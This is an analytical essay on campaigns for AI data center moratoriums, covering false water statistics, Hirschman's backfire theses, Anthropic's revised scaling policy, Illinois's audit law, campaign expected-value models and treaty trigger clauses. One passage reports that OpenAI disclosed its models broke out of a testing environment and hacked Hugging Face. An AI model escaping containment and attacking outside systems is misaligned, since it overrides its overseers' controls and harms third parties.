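The University of Virginia researchers asked people who did not support a local data center how large a tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, although 22 percent wanted more than $1 million. Accepting $10,000 suggests only weakly that a person does not believe AI might kill their children, because someone with that fear could reasonably think that a single building makes no difference to the risk. A more revealing question would be whether opponents would still want a national moratorium if data centers were silent, used no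 local water and paid for all their own power.

### Disputed claims about water and electricity

In one poll, only 8 percent of people who opposed data centers knew of any near their home, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). Most of the others must have formed their views from what they read and heard, so it matters whether campaigners and reporters get the facts right.

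Food & Water Watch's *The People Have Spoken* (2026) accuses data centers of raising their neighbors' bills and "taking their drinking water." Masley thinks most popular claims about water are misleading and some are wrong, such as the claim that each chatbot prompt uses a bottle of water. He also criticizes a *New York Times* headline about taps that ran dry after Meta built a data center next door. The article was about the building's construction, not the water it uses in operation. Legislators should care about that difference, even if a neighbor with a dry tap may not, because a limit on water for cooling would not have helped.

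Still, a dry city can have good reason to protect its water supply even if the figure for a single prompt is nonsense. Amazon withdrew from a project in Tucson because of local objections to its cooling systems, according to Caltech. In Fort Worth, a city commission that studied data centers for months recommended requiring closed-loop cooling to save water, CBS News reported.

Electricity is similar. The Cornell researchers found that data centers had pushed up wholesale prices, so an advocate can cite that finding instead of the popular but false statistic that data centers have raised bills by 267 percent. Masley traced that statistic to the wholesale price at one point on the New York grid, near a nuclear plant that had recently closed, and says politicians have repeated it as though it described household bills.

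### Joining, keeping quiet and repeating

In a hypothetical case, an advocate fears a catastrophe from AI and doubts that a moratorium is good policy, but could tolerate parts of one. A county commissioner she knows is drafting a ban on data centers. The advocate offers to support the ban if it also forbids companies to release untested AI models in the county. She admits that the clause probably exceeds the county's powers and explains that she wants people to start asking what an untested model is. The commissioner can accept or refuse, and nobody has lied. Putting the same clause in a ballot measure and counting on voters not to notice it would be less respectable, because they would be approving something they had never considered.

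Suppose she speaks at a rally just after an ally has told the crowd that every prompt uses a bottle of water. She talks about the dangers of AI and doesn't mention the mistake. Nobody can correct every error an ally makes, and audiences don't usually hold one speaker responsible for another. Her silence is harder to defend if the campaign prints the claim above her name, or if she knows that the claim is the main reason the ban is winning. If somebody asks her about the claim, she should answer honestly.

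If she prints the bottle-of-water claim on her own leaflet knowing it is false, she is lying. She can't excuse this as an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people support a measure for different reasons that they actually hold, because she has given her readers a reason she knows is bad. A campaigner who repeats the claim because she believes it is only mistaken, though anyone should check a number that supports their case so well.

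Masley writes that, to his knowledge, no AI safety group is spreading the false statistics. He says that most of the groups he knows will patiently explain what is wrong with the water claims if asked, and that no one senior in the field has told him to stop correcting those claims. He cannot vouch for everybody. But if he is roughly right, safety advocates are more likely to have to decide when to speak up than to be tempted to lie.

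### Masley's case for honesty

Masley has a stake in this, since he made his name disputing claims about data centers, and he admits that his opinions may be convenient for him. He also believes that most communities would accept data centers if they knew all the benefits and drawbacks. An advocate can reject that belief and still agree with him about false statistics.

He begins by arguing that safety advocates ask the public to believe something extreme, that machines could endanger civilization within a lifetime. People reasonably suspect that anyone who believes this will use it as an excuse to break ordinary rules. If advocates lie about water, where others can check their claims, they confirm the suspicion and give people a reason to ignore their warnings about AI, which are much harder to check.

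This is plausible, but Masley does not measure how much trust a lie would lose, and honesty does not obviously help people in public debate. A sympathetic reader of his essay made this objection, pointing out that people invent all sorts of things about effective altruists, whose movement tries to use evidence to do the most good and is generally committed to accuracy. The campaign against data centers has hardly suffered for its errors either, since opposition kept growing while the 267 percent figure continued to circulate.

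But the reader added that a record of being honest and right might matter to influential people, and had personally been won over by one. That is a single case, but AI safety does depend heavily on a small number of attentive people, as the campaign against missile defenses did. Honesty also matters more for a safety advocate than for a resident in a zoning fight, because the advocate will return the next year to ask the same legislators to believe something stranger, while the resident is done once she wins.

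The possible gain from a lie is also small when the ban is local. At the upper end of Narayanan's estimate, a one-year state ban slows AI by 10 hours. If a false claim about water raised the ban's chance of passing by 10 percentage points, the lie would slow AI by an average of one hour. Even a slight loss of trust could outweigh that. A national ban with strict export controls might slow AI much more, so someone who cares only about consequences could not rule out every lie on this basis.

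Masley also worries about who would join. He expects bad statistics to attract people who think lazily about AI or refuse to question their side's numbers, whereas AI safety depends on careful judgment under great uncertainty. He adds that people who think prompting AI is terribly wasteful often also think AI is useless, so they never seriously ask whether it could become dangerous. He bases this on his own experience, not on a survey. He doesn't want advocates to shun people who once believed the statistics.

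The concern about recruits applies much more to a research group than to an electoral campaign. A research group would suffer if it filled up with people who did not check figures, but a bill needs votes, and a careless voter's vote counts as much as anyone's. Such votes may not last, though. If people oppose a data center because they think it will drain the water supply, a developer can win some of them back with a better cooling system.

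In a separate essay, Masley had cited a survey that seemed to show this happening on a large scale, with support rising by 31 points once voters learned that a data center would recycle the same water for ten years. A commenter pointed out that the figure was actually the percentage of people who had become more favorable than before, which might mean only that they were slightly less hostile. Masley left the passage in place but added a retraction.

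That exchange is a small example of what Masley most wants to protect, a debate that stays open to correction. Nobody knows exactly how advanced AI might go wrong, and he assumes he has many blind spots. He compares the present with the 1930s, when someone could have inferred from the discovery of the neutron that nuclear weapons were possible, without knowing how countries would behave once they had them. If that person had won followers by trickery, rivals would have had good reason to use tricks too. By the time the weapons arrived, people would have been too attached to their own camps to adjust.

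One group's honesty cannot keep a debate open if everyone else is lying, and the group's restraint disadvantages it while its opponents share the benefit. But advocates also have to be able to correct themselves, and they have more control over that. If good evidence appeared that a moratorium was raising the risk of catastrophe, a safety group that had recruited its members with false claims about water would find it very hard to persuade them to stop supporting the moratorium.

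## Are claims of backfire too easy to make?

Claims that a policy defeats its own purpose are much more common than evidence that it does. Critics have for more than two centuries accused reforms of backfiring, and the economist Albert Hirschman thought they did so far too readily. In his lecture *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (1988), which became the first chapter of *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), he sorted the standard objections to reform into three theses.

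The *perversity thesis* holds that a reform will worsen the problem it addresses. Acting on such a claim can evidently do harm too, as it did with the English Poor Laws, one of Hirschman's examples. These laws gave public assistance to the poor, and critics argued that the aid rewarded idleness and so created more poverty. In 1834 Parliament accepted this argument and limited assistance to workhouses, made harsh enough to deter applicants. The workhouses provoked riots and led Dickens to write *Oliver Twist*, and the argument behind them stayed discredited for a long time.

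The *futility thesis* holds that a reform will change nothing important. One of the book's examples, according to Sunstein (2022) in *The rhetoric of reaction redux*, is Alexis de Tocqueville's work on the French Revolution, which suggested that the upheaval had changed France much less than people supposed.

The *jeopardy thesis* is the argument that a reform may be good in itself but endangers something people have already won. Friedrich Hayek used it against the welfare state. He argued that a government with the exclusive power to provide certain services would have to use that power to coerce people, which would threaten their freedom.

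### Why Hirschman thought perverse effects were rare

Hirschman accepted that policies sometimes backfire, but he thought side effects usually cancel only part of a policy's benefit. For example, drivers who wear seat belts may drive less carefully. Suppose a belt cuts the chance of dying in a crash by 40 percent, and belted drivers crash more often by a fraction c. Deaths then return to their old level only if

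0.6 × (1 + c) = 1

which makes c about 67 percent. Drivers would have to become very reckless before belts cost lives. Even the economist Sam Peltzman, whose 1975 study of car safety rules made this worry famous, found that the rules were futile, not perverse, as Sunstein points out.

Some policies hardly affect behavior. For example, people don't blind themselves to qualify for a disability benefit. Hirschman also argued that governments make most policy in small, repeated steps, so they have a good chance of noticing a perverse effect and correcting it.

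He suspected that people like the perversity thesis partly because predicting that a reform will backfire makes them seem more perceptive than everyone else. Hirschman had met this attitude in Colombia, where most accounts of a 1936 land reform, Law 200, claimed that it had led landowners to evict the tenants it was supposed to help. After studying the historical record, he concluded that critics had treated the law unfairly and that it had done a variety of useful things.

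These are good reasons for suspicion, but Hirschman collected arguments and did not count how often policies backfire. His point about correction also applies better to some measures than to others. Denton can let its 90-day moratorium expire if it causes trouble. If a national halt ruined the leading AI companies, as Leicht expects, Congress could not bring them back by repealing it.

### The objections to a moratorium

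Critics of the data center moratorium use all three theses, and each objection calls for different evidence.

| Thesis | Objection | What a critic has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Perversity | A domestic halt would move AI development to more dangerous places | How much would move, and how much more dangerous it would be there |
| Futility | Local bans only send projects to the next county | That companies replace the lost computing power quickly |
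| Futility | The federal bill will never pass | That support cannot reach 60 senators |
| Jeopardy | The campaign will drag other AI safety policy into a partisan fight | That officials or legislators have withdrawn support for that policy |
| Jeopardy | A halt would end the democracies' lead in AI | That the lead exists, makes people safer and would not survive a halt |

Leicht makes most of these objections himself. To support the claim that the bill will fail, he recalls that Sanders and Hawley have agreed before, for example on capping credit card interest, and that little came of it. He considers hasty disruption of AI politics the greatest threat to his own, more moderate program. This is a typical jeopardy argument, because the accomplishments he wants to protect are recent and fragile. He also cites the policy writer Dean W. Ball's view that a pause in one country would have terrible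 consequences for Americans' rights and liberties. That objection is close to Hayek's complaint and concerns something other than preventing a catastrophe, though it may still be a good reason to oppose a pause.

Hirschman noticed that it is hard to argue both that a reform will do nothing and that it will do great damage, so different critics usually make the two arguments. In the moratorium dispute, evidence for one often counts against the other. If local bans slow AI by only a few hours, as Narayanan estimates, they can't be moving much of the industry abroad. Critics who fear that the industry will move abroad have to show that a ban would greatly reduce construction at home, which is also what the ban's supporters hope for.

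Leicht thinks that the bill will probably fail, that it would do damage if it passed, and that the campaign will damage AI politics either way. These claims are consistent, but because the bill is so unlikely to pass, his case depends mostly on the harm from the campaign, for which he has the least evidence.

Critics also tend to call a measure futile when its effect is small. Sunstein gives the example of an antismoking program that prevents 1,000 deaths a year in the United States, where smoking kills about 480,000. That is only about 0.2 percent of the deaths, but at the usual value of $10 million per life, preventing them is worth $10 billion, which should be compared with the cost of the program. Similarly, a ten-hour delay in AI progress may not be worth a lawsuit, but critics can't know that without weighing the two.

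### What a credible claim has to supply

Backfire claims can be precise. Many American employers enroll new workers in a retirement plan automatically, and the law professors Ryan Bubb and Richard Pildes have argued that this often lowers total savings. More workers join, but they start at a low contribution rate, such as 3 percent of pay, and many never change it.

Suppose that 40 of 100 equally paid workers would have joined by themselves and saved 8 percent, which comes to 3.2 percent of the payroll. With automatic enrollment 90 workers take part. If the original 40 still save 8 percent and the other 50 save 3 percent, the total rises to 4.7 percent. If a share x of the original 40 drop to 3 percent, the total is

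4.7 − 2x

percent of the payroll, so automatic enrollment backfires only if x is above 75 percent. An employer could check this by comparing workers hired just before and just after the change. If the policy did turn out to backfire, the employer could raise the starting rate instead of dropping automatic enrollment.

Any credible claim of backfire needs three things. The critic has to describe a mechanism, including who would behave differently and why. The critic also has to estimate the size of the damage and compare it with the direct benefit, at least well enough to find the break-even point. Finally, the critic should name an observation that would count against the claim, preferably before anyone has looked for it.

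Leicht's claim about displacement has a plausible mechanism, but he doesn't estimate how much development would move abroad or how much more dangerous it would be there, and he doesn't say what evidence would change his mind. His argument could also account for almost any outcome. If the moratorium fails, he could say it made AI politics worse, and if it passes, he could say Congress left out the treaty.

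Events could still test his claim. If the pauses that governors have promised take effect in 2027 and companies hardly increase their plans for overseas sites, displacement abroad is probably weaker than he fears. The test would be imperfect because companies could also move to other states.

### False assurance

Leicht's preferred program of transparency rules, outside audits and later targeted laws deserves the same scrutiny. Under it, governments would hire people who can use what companies disclose and closely supervise the auditors. He thinks governments could put the program in place within months to years.

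The published reply to Leicht's essay argues that this is hopelessly inadequate. An audit is meant partly to find out whether an AI system is too dangerous, and Leicht does not explain what should happen if it is and only a global pause would help. The reply adds that advocates have already wasted three years on weak proposals.

A more serious charge is *false assurance*, which occurs when a measure makes people feel safer than they are, so that they take fewer other precautions. Suppose that without audits, other safeguards, such as pressure from officials, would stop 40 percent of dangerous models before release. Audits catch 30 percent of the dangerous models, but everyone relaxes about the rest, and the other safeguards now stop only a share h of those. The audits do harm if

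(1 − 0.3) × (1 − h) > 1 − 0.4

which is true if h is below about 14 percent. People would have to become very complacent. But if the audits caught only 10 percent of dangerous models, they would do harm whenever h was below 33 percent, so a modest loss of caution would be enough. The danger of false assurance is greatest when the audit is weak.

Companies may also promote a modest measure to avoid a stronger one. Chater and Loewenstein (2022), in *The rhetoric of reaction, extended*, cite the oil company BP, which popularized the personal carbon footprint, and the packaging and soft drink companies that funded a long campaign against litter. Both efforts encouraged people to see the problem as individual behavior rather than a lack of industry regulation. An AI company could similarly welcome a disclosure rule because it costs less than a limit on its models.

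Sunstein calls this an "argument from distraction" and thinks the evidence for it is very weak. Surveys like the crowding-out experiments on carbon taxes cannot show that any country went without a tax because a nudge was available, and nobody can observe what a country would have done without the nudge. He adds that companies may support a modest reform that is good, or oppose an ambitious one that is bad. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since Sunstein co-wrote the book that made nudges famous and Loewenstein helped run the experiments.

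Chater and Loewenstein reply that advocates of large reforms are also accused of doing harm. Richard Thaler, Sunstein's co-author, has told them that American politics is too broken for such reforms, so proposing them risks undermining the good that nudges can do. Leicht makes a similar argument against the moratorium. Advocates of a pause, in turn, argue that audits hold it back, much as Chater and Loewenstein argue that nudges hold back larger reforms. Neither side of the AI debate has shown that the other's proposal is holding back its own.

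Defenders of the moderate program have a good reply to the charge that it wastes time. Governments cannot write or enforce strict rules on AI models without people who understand the models, information about what companies do, and auditors who know how to check that information. Modest measures could supply all of these. Three measures from 2026 offer some evidence on whether they do.

### Anthropic's revised safety policy

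In 2023, the AI company Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework that set out which protections the company's models would need as they became more capable. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026). Frameworks of this kind later served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union, which supports the capacity-building reply.

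Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the promise to act regardless of what competitors did. The company now separates its own plans from the stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

Anthropic's reason is itself a claim of backfire. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This applies Leicht's argument about a domestic halt to a single company, and it has the same gap. The mechanism is plausible, but the policy contains no estimate of how much safety the world would lose, and Anthropic acknowledges in it that the situation has not yet arisen. Anthropic also profits from the conclusion. Its argument may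 still be right, but outsiders have more reason to ask for the estimate.

Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals in place of the old promise. It describes these goals as "not hard commitments" and will grade itself on them in public. It must also publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It has separately committed to following the industry-wide recommendations if it can be confident that other developers are doing the same.

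According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), by April 2 the company had met two of its goals by launching a set of ambitious research projects and writing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. These may be useful, but starting projects and writing a report don't show that the models became safer. The company replaced the first goal with more detailed ones for the projects under way and stated more clearly that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. Later that month it made the policy somewhat stricter by letting its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers. In May it revised its threshold for AI that could help produce new chemical or biological weapons. The changelog lists a fourth update on July 8.

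A policy that a company can rewrite this often is easy to correct, as Hirschman would want, but also easy to loosen. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of safety tests three days late. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying this would prevent rushed work. The explanation is reasonable, and outsiders could judge it only because the company had reported its lapse. But a regulated company normally cannot extend its own deadlines after missing one.

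The policy has also produced some knowledge. Two weeks before the February rewrite, Anthropic said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an important threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that crossing the threshold was becoming harder to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. That admission should be very useful to a legislator deciding whether companies can test their own models.

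### Illinois's audit law and the White House accord

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) became law in July. It borrows heavily from California's and New York's laws, which require developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Illinois was the first state to add a yearly audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law firm Cooley (2026) suggests that this could be the next phase of AI regulation, in which companies have to show that their safety processes work as intended, not just describe them.

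Two states required disclosure and then a third required audits, which is roughly the progression Leicht hopes for. The earlier laws probably helped, since Illinois could copy their definitions and thresholds. But concern about AI was growing anyway, and Illinois might have required audits without the earlier laws.

The Illinois law has not yet produced any audits. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audit requirement begins a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $3 million per violation, as Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reported. That is not much for a company that trains frontier models. Amendments also clarified who may act as an auditor and what an audit should cover, partly to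 address concerns from Anthropic. These changes could reflect industry influence or just careful drafting.

SB 315 also blocks some stricter local rules, a drawback its supporters should consider. It reserves the regulation of AI to the state, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An Illinois county presumably could not attach a rule about untested AI models to a data center ban, even if its voters wanted one. The loss is probably small, since few counties would have tried.

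The audits might also give false assurance. If an auditor checks whether a company follows its own safety processes, the company could weaken those processes and still pass. Anthropic's February revision shows that even a company known for its concern about safety may withdraw a major promise. An audit could at least make such a change harder to hide, and a legislature could later decide which promises companies may not withdraw.

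The weakest of the three measures is the accord that President Trump and six technology executives signed at the White House on September 29. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it, and on October 4 he named Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force," Gizmodo reported.

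An appointment is a small result, but the accord is too recent to expect much more from it. False assurance is a greater danger here than in Illinois, because politicians can cite the accord as proof that somebody is checking the companies, while a company that ignored it would face no penalty. The claim of backfire would be stronger if legislators who had favored a binding law stopped supporting one and gave the accord as their reason. Evidence against it would be companies publishing their auditors' criticisms and Congress using them to write rules.

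### Whether the burden of proof is equal

A claim of harm should meet the same standard whether the measure is a moratorium or an audit. Neither side has met it. Leicht has not shown how much AI development would move abroad, and his critics have not shown how much audits would reduce people's vigilance. For now, each side can reasonably call the other's proposal risky or inferior, but not harmful.

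People who claim that a measure does good also bear a burden of proof. In the same book, Hirschman criticized progressives, who tend to assume that all good reforms support one another, or that only immediate action can prevent disaster. He concluded that action and inaction both carry dangers, and that people should assess both. Advocates of a pause often assume that the danger is close, while Leicht assumes that there is time to learn. Both assumptions are forecasts, and the choice between the measures depends heavily on them. For example, if there is a 30 percent chance that a catastrophic system will appear before Illinois's audits begin in 2028, the audits cannot reduce that risk, however well they work afterwards.

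How much evidence people should demand before adopting a measure is a separate question. They should demand more when a mistake would do more harm and be harder to reverse. A national halt with no end date therefore needs a stronger case than a county's 90-day pause or a reporting rule. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is likely and near can reply that failing to halt would be the irreversible mistake, but that reply depends on the forecast and needs its own evidence.

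Supporters of moderate measures need stronger evidence when they claim that those measures are enough. A legislator could vote for yearly audits on fairly weak evidence, because they cost little and she could amend the law later. She would need much better evidence to tell voters that the audits had made a pause unnecessary.

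## Weighing a campaign and repairing its flaws

Safety advocates have to decide whether to back a moratorium long before anyone can measure its effects. A formula for the expected value of a campaign shows which missing facts matter most to the decision and how much advocates could gain by drafting the bill differently, though it can't supply those facts.

### The expected value of a campaign

Suppose Congress passes the whole plan with probability p, passes a partial version with probability q, and otherwise passes nothing. Let W be the value of the whole plan and H the value of the partial version. S is the value of a campaign that enacts nothing but changes later politics, for better or worse. The campaign's expected value is

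pW + qH + (1 − p − q)S

Zero stands for a world in which nobody campaigned, so a negative total means the campaign is harmful. The table uses W = 8 and H = −2, the invented values from the earlier comparison of a domestic halt with and without an international limit.

| p | q | S | Whole plan | Partial version | No law | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.16 | −0.20 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
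| 0.02 | 0.10 | −0.5 | 0.16 | −0.20 | −0.44 | −0.48 |
| 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.16 | −0.60 | 0.14 | −0.30 |

In the top two rows, the expected effects of the possible laws almost cancel out. Congress passes nothing 88 percent of the time, so the verdict depends on how the failed campaign affects later politics. The campaign breaks even if S is about 0.05. In the bottom row, a failed campaign would do some good, but Congress is three times as likely to pass the partial version, and the expected damage from that version exceeds all the expected benefits.

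A campaign can therefore become more dangerous as it gains votes. If p stays at 0.02 and S at 0.2, the total drops below zero once q exceeds about 16 percent. Advocates who joined when the bill was hopeless would need to reconsider their support if a president who might sign it took office.

Someone who thinks a domestic halt would help even without a treaty would use a positive H. With H = 2, the bottom row is 0.90, but the middle row is still negative, at −0.08. Even someone who would welcome a bare construction ban can therefore have reason to stay out of a campaign that will probably fail and do political damage.

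### How a failed campaign changes politics

*Sanders's Data Center Moratorium Is Risky Strategy for AI*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, considers how S could be positive or negative. Even if the bill fails, it could bring the idea of a pause into mainstream debate. But it could also lead people to see later proposals to control computing power as left-wing environmentalism "dressed up in safety language." The post cites conservatives in the technology industry, whose backlash against what they saw as progressive overreach, it says, still shapes AI policy.

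Some events since the bill's introduction count against a strongly negative S. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face. Days later, a Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful models, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Another bipartisan pair proposed the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and let the government intervene when a model poses a catastrophic risk. At least some Republicans were therefore still willing to sponsor AI safety bills.

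The demand for a mutual pause also gained some support. In September, 17 Democratic senators urged President Trump to seek an AI safety agreement with China and to consider a pause by both countries, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). But no Republican joined them, and Senate talks on a bipartisan safety bill had stalled by the end of that month, as Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

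All of this might have happened without the moratorium bill. The Hugging Face attack alone gave legislators reason to act, and senators can fail to agree for many reasons. Assigning S a value of 0.5 or −0.5 is therefore still a guess.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula compares a campaign with doing nothing, so it can't show whether the same effort would do more good elsewhere. Suppose the advocates in the top row could instead work for an audit law worth 2. If they raised its chance of passing by 30 percentage points, their work would be worth 0.6, more than the 0.40 from the moratorium campaign. If they raised it by only 10 points, their work would be worth 0.2, and the moratorium campaign would be the better choice. Advocates can't assume that a moderate proposal will pass, as the stalled talks in the Senate show.

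The formula can also be used to evaluate the whole campaign, but most advocates decide only whether to join it. Leicht and his critic agree that a movement against AI will exist whether or not safety advocates take part. If S is zero, each percentage point that safety advocates add to p adds 0.08 to the result, and each point they add to q subtracts 0.02. Joining therefore helps if they raise the chance of the whole plan by more than a quarter as much as they raise the chance of the partial version. The critic thinks they can steer the movement enough to do this. Leicht expects them to make it more popular without getting the treaty they want.

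The three outcomes are less separate than they appear in the formula. Setting H at −2 means assuming that a domestic halt would never lead to a treaty. If it might, H is higher. A partisan fight also continues after a law passes, so W and H should each include their own political after-effects.

None of the inputs is measured, so a total such as 0.40 looks more exact than it is. An advocate would do better to calculate the total with the highest and lowest values she finds believable. If the total's sign changes within that range, she can't decide whether to join from the formula alone, but she knows what to investigate.

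### Non-severability clauses and expiry dates

Advocates have little control over how the public will remember a failed campaign, but they can write a bill so that a partial version is less likely or does less damage.

Courts sometimes strike down one part of a law and leave the rest in force. A *non-severability clause* prevents this by declaring that if one of certain parts is invalid, the others are too. Illinois used one in a 2013 law that reduced the yearly increases in public employees' pensions. In return, the law lowered employees' contributions and promised more reliable state funding. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the reductions violated the state constitution, and it struck down the whole law. Without the clause, the state might have lost the savings and still had to honor the concessions it made in return.

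A similar clause in the federal moratorium could end the construction ban if a court struck down the export ban. But AI companies could then bring down the whole law by defeating its weakest part in court. The clause also wouldn't restrain legislators, who could delete both it and the export ban before they voted. Leicht is mainly worried about what legislators will do, so the clause answers little of his objection.

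An *expiry date*, or sunset clause, limits how long a harmful law can do damage. The federal ban on many semiautomatic assault weapons, passed in 1994 with a ten-year limit, ended in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. Supporters who accept an expiry date risk losing the law this way, since they will need a majority again to renew it. New York's data center order, which pauses state environmental permits, lasts at most a year, according to Brookings. Three Indigenous groups have called for a three-year moratorium on tribal lands, according to the AI Now Institute.

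The U.S. Senate bill has neither device, so a construction ban that was backfiring would continue for as long as Congress was deadlocked. If a one-year limit reduced the damage of a domestic halt from −2 to −0.5, the bottom row of the table would rise from −0.30 to about 0.15. This assumes the limit would not also cut short the whole plan. The drafters could prevent this by letting the halt continue if a treaty was in force.

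### Trigger clauses

A *trigger clause* delays a rule until a condition is met, often that enough other parties have accepted the same rule. The National Popular Vote compact is an agreement among American states to give their presidential electors to the candidate with the most votes nationwide. A state that did this alone could give its electors to someone its own voters had rejected. The compact therefore takes effect only when its members have at least 270 of the 538 electors, enough to decide an election. Maryland was the first to join, in 2007. Members have kept their old rules in the meantime, so joining early has done them little harm, but the compact still has not reached 270 electors.

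The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only after at least 55 countries had ratified it, including industrial countries responsible for at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Enough countries had ratified by 2002, but the United States, with about 36 percent of the emissions, had refused. Without Russia, which had about 17 percent, the remaining industrial countries could reach only about 47 percent, so Russia could decide whether the treaty took effect. It ratified in late 2004, after the European Union had agreed to support Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and the treaty came into force the following February.

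Kyoto's rule prevented a few small countries from having to cut emissions by themselves, but it let the treaty take effect without its largest industrial emitter and gave Russia a chance to bargain. A similar rule for an AI treaty could have the same flaws. It might, for example, require countries that together hold 80 percent of the world's AI computing power to join. Lacalle puts the United States' share at 72 percent and China's at 10 percent, so the United States and other countries could meet the threshold without China. A drafter who considered China essential would have to name it in the rule, and China could then demand something in return for joining.

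### Tying a domestic halt to a treaty

Leicht predicts that politicians would pass a domestic ban and add "a pinky promise to take care of the hard questions later." To address this, a bill could make the ban depend on a treaty. For example, the ban could start 90 days after a treaty limiting AI training came into force for both the United States and China, and be suspended if either withdrew. Legislators could still pass the ban first, but it would have no effect without the treaty.

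A trigger would also ease the disagreement between Leicht and his critic over whether national security officials or the president would turn a domestic halt into an international one. Nobody would have to intervene, and the president would have a standing offer to take to Beijing.

If the trigger reduced the harm of a domestic law from −2 to zero, the bottom row of the table would rise from −0.30 to 0.30. Zero may be too generous, because politicians could claim to have paused AI while companies carried on as before. Leicht also thinks the United States lacks the influence over its allies and the leverage over China to get such a treaty quickly. If he is right, the law would go unused for years, and he could still call the campaign inferior, but he would have a much weaker case for calling it harmful.

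But most of the coalition has no reason to wait for China. In a Pew poll cited by Mother Jones, nearly 40 percent of Americans considered data centers bad for the environment and for home energy costs, and 30 percent thought they made life worse for people nearby. A treaty would do nothing for these people while it was under negotiation. Politicians who wanted to run on having stopped construction would also dislike waiting, and might remove the trigger.

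Losing allies would also reduce the attention that a failed campaign could attract. In the top row of the table, suppose a trigger made the partial version harmless but halved p and q to 0.01 and 0.05. The total would be

0.08 + 0.94S

which is less than the original 0.40 if S falls below about 0.34. If S stayed at 0.5, adding the trigger would be worth it even with half the chance of passing anything. An advocate who thinks a domestic halt would do good by itself would see no benefit in a trigger at all, because it would only postpone that good.

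Drafters could try to keep both groups by starting the ban at once and letting it expire after two years unless a treaty was in force. Residents would get a pause, and the expiry date would limit the damage from a halt in one country. But AI companies could get rid of the ban by waiting or by lobbying against the treaty. Drafters could also protect residents from higher electricity prices immediately and attach the trigger only to the halt. Allies who cared mainly about those prices might then stop campaigning once they had that protection, although they would have no reason to oppose the treaty.

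### Pause proposals that depend on others

The federal moratorium has no such trigger. Its ban would begin on the day of enactment, whatever other countries did. The export clause imposes a condition on foreign governments, but it only determines who may buy American hardware. The bill's findings nevertheless quote a 2023 open letter that said a pause should "include all key actors."

Treaty drafts come closer to what Leicht's objection requires, though the condition for taking effect can be too weak to help. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed banning AI systems that take more than 10²⁴ operations to develop. The treaty would take effect 60 days after any two countries ratified it. If the United States and Iceland ratified it, the United States would have to stop developing such systems while China could continue.

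The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to prevent superintelligence, avoids this problem by starting with the two leading countries, the United States and China. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a draft agreement between them that other countries could join later. The agreement would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and move larger groups of AI chips into monitored sites. The two governments would first take smaller steps toward it, such as tracking chips and telling each other about major training runs in advance.

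The full draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), also sets terms for withdrawal. A government would have to give 12 months' notice before leaving. During that time it would have to remove its large groups of AI chips and its chipmaking equipment from its territory, or make them permanently unusable. The draft acknowledges that this would be difficult to enforce, citing North Korea's withdrawal from the nuclear nonproliferation treaty despite the sanctions that followed.

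A treaty could also require a pause only once there is evidence of danger. Existential Risk Observatory's *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* recommends that a group of countries including at least the United States and China agree now to pause once AI comes too close to escaping human control. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) makes the case for this treaty and reviews proposals made since 2023. Governments might find it easier to sign because they could continue developing AI for now. But somebody would have to recognize the danger in time, and countries would have an incentive to dispute the warning when it came. Residents who oppose a data center would have to wait both for China to agree to the treaty and for that warning.

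Protesters have asked companies for something similar. *Stop The AI Race March* makes a single demand, that the head of every leading AI company publicly promise to pause if all the others do. Michaël Trazzi, an organizer, extended the condition to China. He expected about 200 people from 13 groups to march in San Francisco on July 11, and quoted the blogger Scott Alexander's estimate that half the participants came from "random anti-data-center-type groups." If so, a conditional demand doesn't drive away all such allies, although joining a march is much easier for them than giving up on an immediate ban.

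*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* applies the idea to individual employees. Researchers would promise to stop improving AI models for a set number of months, but only if enough colleagues at every frontier company in the world signed too. A survey would first find out whether any version of the pledge could attract signatures. Nobody would have to risk a job by walking out alone, but researchers at a single company could block the stoppage everywhere by declining to sign.
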